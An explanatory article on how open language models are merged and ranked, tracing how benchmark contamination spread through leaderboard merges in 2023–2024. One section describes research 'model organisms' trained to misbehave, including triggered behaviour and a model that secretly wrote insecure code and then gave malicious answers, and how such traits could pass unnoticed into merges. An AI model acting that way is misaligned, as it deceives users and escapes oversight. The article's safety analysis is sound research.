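# Merged open language models: leaderboard competition, hidden ancestry and the risk of inheriting a misaligned research model

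## How open models are merged, ranked and documented

Model merging means making a new neural network by doing arithmetic on the parameters of existing ones, usually without further training. From late 2023, hobbyists and small firms merged open language models, which are similar to the models behind commercial chatbots but can be downloaded. Their merges took many of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models. People then merged these merged models with each other, and after a few rounds it was often hard to tell which models had gone into a highly ranked one.

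This history matters for AI safety because researchers also publish models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, so that others can study them. Anyone can merge these models into others, just as they would any other open model. How worrying this is depends on how merging works, how people choose which models to merge, and what they document afterwards.

### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

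A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and alter the weights.

Developers produce a base model by training on up to trillions of tokens, at great expense. Much community work builds on base models such as Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Other people train a base model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, and the result is called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning changes individual weights only slightly, usually by less than 0.002, according to *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

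A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The models combined directly are its parents. Its ancestors are its parents, grandparents and so on, and its lineage is the full record of them. A merge of two 7B models is normally another 7B model, which takes no more compute to run than either parent. *Model soups* (2022) reports a similar benefit in image recognition, where averaging the weights of several fine-tunes gave better accuracy than picking the best one, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

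### Why the parents normally share a base model

There is no obvious reason why averaging two networks should give a working network. For two networks with separate origins it generally doesn't.

Averaging separately trained networks works poorly partly because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to French followed by one that responds to computer code, and a second network has the same two units in reverse order. Both networks compute the same thing, but averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond weakly to both. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements. Two separately trained networks therefore have practically no chance of matching by luck. Fine-tunes of one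 base model avoid this problem because they inherit its arrangement and hardly change it.

Experimenters test whether two models are compatible by measuring the loss, or prediction error, at points along the straight line between their weights. A rise in loss between the two is called a barrier, and a merge made there will perform badly. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran this test on image classifiers. They found no barrier between two fine-tunes of one pretrained network, but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from identical random weights.

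The distance between the parents' weights explains some of this. Song and Zheng give a standard bound. Under smoothness assumptions, and if both parents have finished training, the loss of an equal average exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most (K/8)·d², where d is the distance and K measures how sharply the loss can curve. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on a set of clip-art images, the fine-tunes were 178 units apart and the networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. At equal curvature, this makes the bound about 21 times larger for the networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the distances were much more similar, 200 for the fine-tunes and 255 for the networks trained from scratch, so distance can't be the full explanation.

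Models that don't share a base can sometimes be merged, though ordinary community merges still depend on a shared one. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes aligning separately trained copies of Pythia, a family of research language models, by rearranging each copy without changing its behaviour. For the one-billion-parameter version, alignment reduced the barrier, which is the increase in loss at the worst point between the two models, from 4.60 to 0.23. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's uncertainty, is the exponential of the loss, so at that point it was roughly a hundred times higher before alignment and about a quarter higher after. However, the alignment requires optimization on text data, and the barrier remained much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model. The paper also warns that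 merges may inherit unsafe behaviour from their sources, and that easier merging could obscure where a model came from.

### The formulas

The symbol θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the weights of the fine-tunes, and θₘ for the weights of the merge. Each is a list of billions of numbers, and the operations below act on corresponding entries.

Linear averaging gives each parent a mixing weight w, with the mixing weights adding up to 1:

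θₘ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, came out of computer animation. It takes exactly two parents and moves along an arc between them instead of a straight line. With Ω for the angle between the two weight vectors and t for the position between them, from 0 to 1:

θₘ = [sin((1−t)Ω) / sin Ω]·θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω]·θ₂

Slerp is meant to keep the merged vector from shrinking, as tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) explains. Linear averaging shortens the vector when the parents point in different directions. When the angle Ω between the parents is small, the two fractions in the slerp formula approach 1−t and t, and slerp becomes linear averaging. Fine-tunes that have moved only slightly from the same base model meet this condition, so using slerp to merge them usually matters less than its popularity might suggest.

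Task arithmetic works with changes instead of whole models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines the task vector of a fine-tune as its weights minus those of the base model, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merge adds the task vectors together, scales the sum by a factor λ and puts it back on the base:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Adding one task vector to the base model with λ = 1 gives the original fine-tune. Subtracting a task vector pushes the model away from what the fine-tune learned.

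Task vectors can interfere with each other. One fine-tune may raise a weight that another lowers, and a change that matters to one parent gets diluted by parents for which that weight is unimportant. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called TIES, short for trim, elect sign and merge. The method first keeps only the largest k percent of entries in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign, multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to θ₀. In the paper's experiments, keeping the top 20 percent of entries performed about as well as keeping all of them.

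DARE (drop and rescale), the method of Yu and colleagues, randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). This leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged, since (1−p)·τ/(1−p) = τ. Task arithmetic or TIES then merges the resulting vectors. Yu and colleagues could delete 90 percent of a fine-tune's changes with little effect on its abilities, and 99 percent in a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, though smaller versions of that model failed at 99 percent. Merging may therefore not remove an unwanted trait that a parent model learned, even if it discards most of that parent's changes.

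A toy model with four weights shows how the methods differ. Fine-tune A changes the base model's weights by (+0.6, −0.1, +0.4, 0) and fine-tune B by (+0.2, −0.5, −0.8, +0.1).

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tune A | 2.60 | −1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tune B | 2.20 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 1.10 |
| Linear average, equal shares | 2.40 | −1.30 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
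| Slerp, t = 0.5 | 2.46 | −1.33 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 2.80 | −1.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| TIES, k = 50%, λ = 1 | 2.60 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| DARE with task arithmetic, p = 0.5, λ = 0.5, one random draw | 2.60 | −1.60 | −0.30 | 1.00 |

A and B change the third weight in opposite directions. In the linear average, these changes mostly cancel, and the merge ends up 0.2 below the base. Under TIES, the merge takes B's value of −0.30 in full because B's change is larger. In the DARE row, the random draw kept A's first two changes and B's second and third. Each was doubled, then halved again by λ. With only four weights, the result depends heavily on which changes are drawn, but over billions of weights the random effects tend to even out.

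Real merges can outscore both parent models. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The linear average outscored both on all six tests, three medical and three general. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 48.44, against 46.37 for the chat model and 33.06 for Meditron. Slerp stayed within half a point of the linear average on every test. DARE combined with TIES did worst of the four methods and scored below the chat model on most tests. This is probably because Meditron's developers had trained it at length on medical text, and Yu and colleagues report that DARE breaks down once training has moved the weights that far. They also found that DARE can fail when given the wrong base model. WizardCoder, a programming model, descends from Code Llama. When they computed its changes relative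 to plain Llama 2 instead and dropped just 10 percent of them, its score on a coding test fell from 63.41 to zero.

### mergekit and its recipe files

Most community merges come out of mergekit, an open-source toolkit from the firm Arcee AI. The user writes no program, only a short recipe file. A recipe for the TIES merge in the table would look like this:

```
merge_method: ties
base_model: base-7b
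models:
  - model: fine-tune-a
    parameters:
      density: 0.5
      weight: 1.0
  - model: fine-tune-b
    parameters:
      density: 0.5
      weight: 1.0
dtype: bfloat16
```

"Density" is the fraction of changes to keep, and "dtype" sets the precision of the stored numbers. A recipe can also set the merged model's vocabulary and conversation format. Mixing weights can vary from layer to layer, so that one parent dominates near the input and the other near the output. With the "passthrough" method, the user copies layers from different models and stacks them into a larger one without averaging them. The popular Goliath-120b was made this way.

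Merging takes little compute because it involves no training. Averaging two 7B models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 21 billion operations, while the merged model needs about 14 billion to generate a single token. Most of the work is reading and writing the files. Mergekit also loads only the weights it needs at a given moment, and Goddard and colleagues write that a merge can therefore run on a personal laptop with little memory and no GPU. Yu and colleagues also made their merges on CPUs.

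A merged model is not always published with its recipe. Arcee AI's *mergekit* writes a description page, or model card, for each merge, but according to its documentation, users may edit or completely rewrite this page before they upload the model. The toolkit can also run several merges in sequence, using the output of earlier merges as ingredients for later ones, and users do not have to publish the intermediate models. Even an accurate recipe names only the direct parents. To trace the ancestry further back, a reader has to find the parents' own model cards, which may not have been filled in.

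### The first Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard's average score gave people a reason to make so many merges. The leaderboard ran every model through the same automatic tests and ranked the models by that score. It used four tests at first, and six by the time merges held many of its top places.

| Test | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | Probability of the answer options |
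| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | Probability of the answer options |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects, four options per question | Probability of the answer options |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | Probability placed on the true answers |
| Winogrande | Working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | Probability of the answer options |
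| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | Final number in the text the model writes |

In five of the leaderboard's six tests, the model never wrote anything. The software supplied the possible answers and measured the probability the model assigned to each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote", which was not one of the options. One scoring method compares only the four answer letters and marks the model correct because the right letter ranked highest among them, but the model fails if it has to generate the answer itself. A model with a defect in the text it generates could therefore do well on most of the leaderboard.

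Such details could change how models ranked. On MMLU, Falcon-40B beat the larger LLaMA-65B by 0.527 to 0.488 under the scoring code the leaderboard first used, but LLaMA-65B won by 0.636 to 0.558 under MMLU's original code. Hugging Face later switched to an updated version of the leaderboard's scoring code that matched the original MMLU code.

Anyone with a public model on the hub could enter it in the leaderboard. The tests ran automatically, as Obot AI's *Open LLM Leaderboard* notes, and used spare capacity on Hugging Face's own computers, so a submitter could try one recipe after another and pay almost nothing. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article on the leaderboard's later overhaul, reports that the leaderboard had two million unique visitors in a year. The results table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows and a column that marks merges.

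The top models within a size class had very close scores. In January 2024, supermario_v2, a merge by Yu and colleagues, ranked first among the 7B models with an average of 75.49, while WestSeverus-7B, one of the models it was merged from, had 75.29. The merge scored higher on four of the six tests and lower on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. A model can raise its six-test average by 0.20 by gaining 1.2 points on a single test. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, that is about sixteen more correct answers.

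Contamination is the presence of benchmark test questions in a model's training data, whether through carelessness or on purpose. It inflates the model's score without improving the skill being tested. The questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard were public, so contamination was always possible, and in 2023 and 2024 some contaminated model families became ancestors of many merges. When Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's six tests in June 2024, it gave contamination as one reason for dropping the original MMLU. The second leaderboard has since closed as well, after Hugging Face had evaluated more than 11,000 models in all.

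None of the six tests measured whether a model gives dangerous advice, deceives its user or behaves differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The closest, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A misaligned model that kept its general knowledge would have lost few points on this leaderboard and could have moved up.

### How an ancestor's share shrinks, or doesn't

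Repeated merging with unrelated models can shrink any one ingredient's share to almost nothing. If model X goes into an equal merge with one other model, its share is 1/2. Merging the result equally with an unrelated model reduces that share to 1/4, the next merge reduces it to 1/8, and after seven merges it is below one percent.

This depends on the word "unrelated". Let both parents be half X, with P and Q as their other halves:

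A = X/2 + P/2

B = X/2 + Q/2

C = A/2 + B/2 = X/2 + P/4 + Q/4

C is still half X, although it is a generation further from X than its parents are, while P and Q have dropped to a quarter each. In general, when A has mixing weight w, the share of X in C is w times its share in A plus (1−w) times its share in B. This is a weighted average, so X's share in C is never lower than the smaller of its shares in A and B. X's share keeps shrinking only if later merges bring in models that don't descend from X, and people who merge the top models on the same leaderboard bring in few of these.

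If a closed pool starts with ten models, one of them X, and people repeatedly form new pools by merging random pairs in equal shares, X's share stays at one tenth on average. The models grow more alike until nearly every one is about one tenth X. If X raises scores, people will pick its descendants more often than chance and its share will climb. Automated recipe search, which tries many mixtures and keeps the highest-scoring ones, has the same effect faster.

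The calculation is exact only for linear averaging. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds both parents' changes at full strength, and TIES keeps some changes in full and drops others. A parent's share of the weights also does not determine how much of its behaviour the merged model shows. A model that is one eighth X may show an eighth of X's habits, none of them, or nearly all of them. Retention, the part of a parent's behaviour still measurable in the merged model, has to be determined by experiment.

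### Models that researchers make misaligned on purpose

AI safety researchers use the term "model organism", borrowed from biology, for a model that they deliberately train to show a harmful or deceptive trait, so that they can study how the trait arises and whether their tools detect or remove it. Some of these models misbehave all the time, and others only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. One way to produce them is through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broad misbehaviour. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and it went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This training can be small in scale and sometimes produces only an adapter, a compact set of added weights that people can share separately and incorporate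 into the full model. A model organism built on a popular open base model shares that base with thousands of community models, which is the main technical condition for merging with them.

For a model organism to end up inside widely used merges, someone would have to choose it as a parent, either knowingly or through an intermediate model with a poor model card. The merge would have to score well enough for others to adopt it. The misbehaviour would have to survive the merging and go unnoticed before the merge spread. Each of these steps might be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the others, so evidence about one is little help in judging the rest.

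Case reports of contaminated or defective ancestors show that unwanted traits have passed through merges, but not how often, and a bad benchmark score does not show that a model is misaligned. Surveys of the hub count merges and named parents at scale, but they depend on what uploaders chose to write. Weight forensics compares the models' parameters directly, so it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, but it requires a candidate ancestor to compare against. Controlled experiments can measure how much of a trait survives merging because the experimenter knows the parents and the mixing weights, but the experimenter's recipes may differ from those that hobbyists use.

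## Contaminated benchmark data passed down through merged models, 2023 to 2024

In December 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that many of its highest-ranked 7B models descended from a model trained on questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six tests. Over the next few weeks they traced the ancestry of one merge after another in public discussion threads, mostly under usernames. These threads and the surviving model cards make this the best-documented case of an unwanted property spreading through merged language models.

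### Test questions in two public datasets

Two public datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback-binarized, contained the questions. People used both for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). With π for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the model it started from, DPO minimizes

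loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how far the model may drift from its starting point. In effect, the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The leaderboard's TruthfulQA score also depended on the probabilities of answers, so DPO on the test's own questions pushes almost directly on it.

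Leaderboard users discussed the issue in a thread titled *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Someone had already reported the TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback. Anyone could find them in Nectar, because each sample is labeled with its source. A user called HDiffusion went through the leaderboard's top 20 and listed ten models that seemed to need a warning. Two soon came off the list because the firm Upstage had trained one of them, SOLAR, on a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other was a fine-tune of SOLAR.

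HDiffusion listed only one of the remaining eight models, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, as having trained on Nectar. HDiffusion included the other seven because they seemed to descend from that model, relying on memory for two whose model pages had disappeared.

### Marcoroni-7B-v3

LeoScorpius also had a suspect ancestor, Marcoroni-7B-v3. A group called AIDC-ai-business made it by applying DPO to MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, which was already a merge. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, an early 2024 post by rishiraj, describes Marcoroni as the contaminated model that Hugging Face missed while it was flagging others.

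The evidence against Marcoroni was circumstantial. Its makers named three training datasets in the thread *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, among them Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback. They said they had removed possible duplicates but didn't explain whether they meant repeats between the datasets or overlap with the benchmarks. Removing duplicates isn't a reliable safeguard against contamination. LMSYS (2023) trained a 13B model on reworded MMLU questions, which the usual duplicate checks missed, and the model scored 85.9 on MMLU.

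Phil337, a frequent critic of the leaderboard, noted that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it started from, which had already been through heavy DPO. Marcoroni also did worse in Phil337's private test, but its makers had uploaded faulty weights, and the corrected version did much better. Phil337 then suggested an innocent explanation for the TruthfulQA gain, that further training might make a merge rely less on what the base model learned, including the falsehoods.

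Hugging Face's maintainers declined to flag Marcoroni without more proof. When the model disappeared from the hub, they marked its results as deleted and closed the thread. Nobody in these threads posted a contamination test of Marcoroni, so calling its descendants "contaminated via Marcoroni" assumes that Marcoroni was contaminated, which was never established.

### From LeoScorpius to MistralTrix

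The model card for viethq188's *LeoScorpius-7B* gives two conflicting pairs of parent models. The text lists Rabbit-7B-v2-DPO-Chat and a merge with "marcoroni-go-bruins" in its name, but the recipe lists Marcoroni-7B-v3 and MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. Marcoroni is probably an ancestor either way, since *Rabbit-7B-v2-DPO-Chat* (2023) was a merge of the two models in the recipe. If the recipe is right, viethq188 merged Marcoroni with its own parent, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, so the merge added little from unrelated models.

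Next, viethq188 trained LeoScorpius-7B on Nectar. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 63.95 to 68.83, adding 0.8 points to the six-test average, several times the gap that could separate neighbouring models at the top. According to viethq188 in *LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO*, the new model ranked first among 7B models and third overall on December 14.

The next two steps took about two days. Jan, which makes an app for running models offline, merged LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO with GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet to make *trinity-v1*. According to the model card, Jan chose these parents because they were the best models on the leaderboard on December 14. A user called rwitz2 then applied DPO to trinity-v1 to make go-bruins-v2.1.1, which by December 16 ranked first among models of any size. Two days later, rwitz2 added a warning that some of the ancestors' training data might be contaminated. By then, another developer,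 quantumai.kr, had built quantum-dpo-v0.1 on go-bruins-v2.1.1.

The lineage is fairly well supported up to this point, but less so for MistralTrix-v1, which a self-described amateur called CultriX made from GML-Mistral-merged-v1 with about an hour of DPO. In a leaderboard thread about the model, the user kno10 traced it back through GML-Mistral-merged-v1, quantum-dpo-v0.1, go-bruins, trinity-v1 and LeoScorpius to Nectar.

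However, the model card for GML-Mistral-merged-v1 and the thread's title both name quantum-v0.01, not quantum-dpo-v0.1. quantumai.kr lists these as separate models, last updated a day apart. They may be closely related, but the thread contains no evidence that they are. nlpguy, in *[FLAG] zyh3826 / GML-Mistral-merged-v1*, first reported that both of the merge's parents were flagged, then corrected this to say that only the DPO version of quantum was. nlpguy thought the point was still valid, and Hugging Face flagged the merge.

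The case against the other parent, mistral-7b-dpo-v5, was weaker still. kno10 guessed that it had been flagged along with one of its maker's merges, which had two contaminated parents. But that merge's card named version 6, not version 5, and a merge's other parents can't contaminate a model that went into it. kno10 also pointed to the models' very similar scores, which are suggestive at best.

CultriX checked the thread cited as the reason for both flags and found neither parent mentioned in it. clefourrier, a Hugging Face maintainer, couldn't recover the reason either. Perhaps someone had linked the wrong thread, or a user had edited the original message. kno10 later found quantum-dpo-v0.1 in a screenshot, where a text search would miss it. This was only weeks after the models came out, and most of the people involved were still there to ask. Comparing the models' weights might have settled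 the question of descent, but nobody in the thread did.

### From Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14

The second line runs from Marcoroni through the merges of Maxime Labonne, whose tutorials many hobbyists followed. One ingredient in this line was EmbeddedLLM's *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023). EmbeddedLLM merged fourteen models, then merged the result with trinity-v1. On December 19, it added a note to the model's card saying that trinity-v1 and two of the fourteen had contamination problems, and announced a new version without those three.

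Replacing trinity-v1 seems to have lowered the merge's score. A version that included trinity-v1 averaged 72.88 on the leaderboard, while *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.4* (2024), which used a different model in the last step, averaged 71.19. Other parts of the merge may also have changed, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, but a developer who took the warnings seriously could expect to drop in the ranking.

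On December 29, ten days after the warning, Labonne published a merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and the old version, v0.1. mlabonne's *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* describes it as the best 7B model on the leaderboard. The data firm Argilla then trained it further with DPO to make *distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp*. Argilla removed GSM8K's training questions from its preference data, but this did not remove whatever the starting model had already learned. Labonne merged Argilla's model with UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 to make Beagle14-7B, then trained that with DPO to make NeuralBeagle14-7B. *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (mlabonne, 2024) reports that the model was first in the 7B category by mid-January 2024. Argilla's *CapybaraHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* mentions that Argilla also trained its own version of Beagle14.

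| Model | Date | How its makers produced it | TruthfulQA | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | By Dec 14, 2023 | DPO on Nectar | 68.83 | 73.92 |
| trinity-v1 | Mid-December 2023 | Merge of LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO and GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet | 69.31 | 74.80 |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Dec 29, 2023 | Merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | 63.54 | 73.01 |
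| Beagle14-7B | By Jan 16, 2024 | Merge of UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 and Argilla's fine-tune of Marcoro14 | 68.88 | 74.76 |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | By Jan 16, 2024 | DPO on Beagle14-7B | 69.93 | 74.74 |

The recipes allow a rough estimate of Marcoroni's share. LeoScorpius-7B, Marcoro14, Beagle14 and the last step of EmbeddedLLM's merge all use the same slerp settings, which favour different parents in different layers but average out at about half each. The slightly different settings of trinity-v1 also average out at about half each. Marcoroni therefore makes up about half of Marcoro14 directly. If the LeoScorpius recipe is right, another 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 comes through EmbeddedLLM's merge, trinity-v1 and LeoScorpius. Marcoroni's total share is then about 9/16 of Marcoro14 and 9/32 of Beagle14, or about 28 percent of the latter. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves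 out several ingredients that may also descend from Marcoroni.

Marcoroni may not explain Beagle14's scores. On TruthfulQA, Marcoro14 scored almost six points below its ancestor trinity-v1, and slightly below LeoScorpius-7B before the Nectar training. The score rose again in Beagle14, after UNA-TheBeagle had been merged in. Users also suspected UNA-TheBeagle of contamination, but had no proof. Beagle14 therefore had suspect ancestors, but it is unclear whether its high TruthfulQA score came from them.

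One user in the discussion under rishiraj's post nevertheless called Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14 "definitely contaminated" and traced them back to Marcoroni. Labonne accepted this and replied, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models". He added that all of these models should be flagged, including his own. He was already trying to rebuild his merges from cleaner models.

### Testing for contamination

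Contamination detectors look for text that a model predicts unusually well, which is a sign that it trained on that text. Many compare the model with a reference model, to allow for text that any model would predict well. SaylorTwift, who led this work at Hugging Face, ran an unreleased tool on the models from HDiffusion's list and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. The results appeared in the thread only as a screenshot.

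Another user tested trinity-v1 for GSM8K contamination with a public tool, using the base model Mistral 7B as the reference. The result, labeled "result < 0.1, %", was 0.95. Read literally, this means the tool's statistic fell below 0.1 for 95 percent of the questions it checked. It doesn't mean that the probability of contamination was 95 percent, or prove that the model had seen 95 percent of the questions. Another participant had proposed a manual check for any model scoring above 0.9, which would have included trinity-v1.

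This result also suggests a second problem, since the TruthfulQA prompts in Nectar can't explain why a model would predict GSM8K questions unusually well. But the user posted no result for a comparable clean model. GSM8K has an official training set with questions in the same style, and a model trained on those, or on data derived from them, might also predict the test questions better than Mistral 7B does.

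Later research gives some reason for caution about such tools. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that none of the detection methods tested could reliably tell contaminated mathematics questions from clean ones. But that study looked at questions picked up by chance in pretraining, and Mathis describes contamination from fine-tuning as more obvious. Most of the suspected contamination in the merges was from fine-tuning.

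To test every model, Hugging Face would have had to run thousands of them again, because the detector needed the probabilities behind each answer and the leaderboard hadn't saved them. One user proposed testing only the few popular models from which the others descended. This would have taken far less computation, but it would have worked only with reliable records of ancestry.

### How flagging worked and why it was slow

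The maintainers kept a list of flagged models by hand, and each entry gave the model's name and a link to the thread that explained the flag. Flagged models stayed on the hub but no longer appeared in the leaderboard's default view. To request a flag, a user opened a thread with the model's name and the reasons for suspecting it. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a proper dataset of contaminated models. A maintainer replied that flagging would not become automatic, because people might flag their competitors' models.

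Anyone with mergekit could make another descendant in a few minutes, while the maintainers checked each reported model individually and had other leaderboard work to do. A flag on a parent didn't carry over to its merges. The maintainers usually didn't flag deleted models, since these no longer appeared in the ranking, so Marcoroni escaped a flag while its descendants stayed on the board. New users could at first post only once a day, and kno10 complained that the forum had no working search for earlier reports.

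Many entries in a copy of the list on Hugging Face link to the same long thread, which helps explain how the reasons for individual flags got lost. The copy also has stray spaces in the name of GML-Mistral-merged-v1, so software looking for an exact match would have missed that entry.

In clefourrier's view, this was mainly a metadata problem. Hugging Face could refuse a submission that had no model card or licence, but it had no good way to make people declare their training data or the parents of a merge. Many makers may also have been unaware of the problem. *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard* suggested that some merged the top scorers without reading the forum, and asked for a warning on the submission page. The maintainers updated their help pages but put off fuller advice on contamination until the second leaderboard.

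### Turdus, a merge parent with disclosed contamination

Turdus was popular even though its contamination was no secret. Daniel Hromada, at the Berlin University of the Arts, applied DPO to NeuralMarcoro14-7B, another of Labonne's models from the Marcoro14 family, using slightly modified questions from the leaderboard's Winogrande test. The first result was *UDKai_Garrulus*, whose card describes it as "intentionally contaminated" and as the first 7B model to average more than 75. Its training took a few minutes on one GPU. Turdus followed on January 12, 2024, trained with one pass over the data instead of two.

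Hromada (2024), in *Turdus*, asked readers to look at the other five tests before flagging the model:

| Test | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

Hromada found it strange that training Turdus on about 1,200 repetitive Winogrande questions could improve its results on unrelated tests. But the gains were all on tests that supply the answer options. On GSM8K, where the model has to write its own answers, Turdus got about 40 fewer questions right. The training may have taught it something about choosing between given options rather than improved its general reasoning. It's hard to conclude more from one training run of one model.

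*MergeTrix-7B* (2024), another model by CultriX, came out three days after Turdus. Its parents were Turdus, UNA-TheBeagle, Argilla's version of Marcoro14 and a merge containing Garrulus, and its description mentions the contamination. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated, and listed merges built on Turdus or Garrulus, including one made from another such merge. Hugging Face flagged the listed models.

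Disclosures on model cards didn't stop people from merging models with high scores. *TurdusTrixBeagle-DARETIES-7B* (2024), published on January 24, combined Turdus with NeuralBeagle14 and a later MergeTrix. It averaged 75.20, higher than NeuralBeagle14. Labonne had already described Turdus on NeuralBeagle14's card as contaminated on purpose. Around March, allknowingroger merged go-bruins-v2.1.1 with quantum-dpo-v0.1 to make *QuantumBruins-7B-slerp*, months after the warnings about both.

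### Whether the flagged models were better anyway

Some users liked the models regardless of their scores. In the thread on Nectar, one user who played fantasy games with language models found go-bruins-v2.1.1 better than any other model they had tried, including some with 20 billion parameters. Another preferred it for humour and for recognizing emotions. clefourrier saw no contradiction, since an inflated mathematics score matters little to someone who wants a storyteller.

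Phil337 partly agreed, saying that the merges were more balanced than earlier 7B models, each of which failed badly at something, but had lost some of their parents' ability in logic and programming. Phil337 estimated that go-bruins deserved an average of about 66 instead of 75. Mixtral Instruct, a larger model with an official average of 72.6, answered most of Phil337's hard questions, while go-bruins and the other Mistral 7B models got nearly all of them wrong. The questions were private, so nobody else could check the results, but a 7B model outranking much larger ones was suspicious in itself.

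The most determined defender of the models was fblgit, who had an obvious stake as the maker of UNA-Cybertron and UNA-TheBeagle. fblgit argued that a few leaked GSM8K questions couldn't raise a model's ARC score by two points, that the improvement was real, and that Hugging Face should replace the bad test instead of flagging the top 50 models. However, training Turdus on questions modelled on Winogrande raised its ARC score by almost two points, while its mathematics got worse. This doesn't directly refute fblgit's first claim, because Turdus wasn't trained on GSM8K, but it does show that a gain on one test is weak evidence against contamination with another.

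The complaint about bad tests is better supported. Labonne agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were poor benchmarks, and thought the current merges seemed to outperform uncontaminated models. Phil337, in *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*, argued that a model can also raise its TruthfulQA score by denying things that are true. A year later, TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a response from TruthfulQA's creators, found that models scored about the same on a corrected version, so earlier models had probably not exploited this flaw much.

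Some of these merges were probably pleasant to talk to and capable for their size, and their leaderboard scores were probably too high. Further training and merging could have improved their conversation while the leaked questions raised their scores. Nobody repeated a merge with uncontaminated versions of the same parent models, which would have separated the two effects.

### How far the case applies to misalignment

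Contamination raised the scores people used to choose parent models, which misalignment may not do. Jan picked the two best models of the day, and one of them ranked so high partly because it had trained on Nectar. A model organism trained to give malicious answers gets no comparable increase in its scores. If its harmful training also makes it slightly worse at ARC or GSM8K, people who choose parents by rank will tend to leave it out. The speed at which contamination spread is therefore a poor guide to how fast misalignment would spread.

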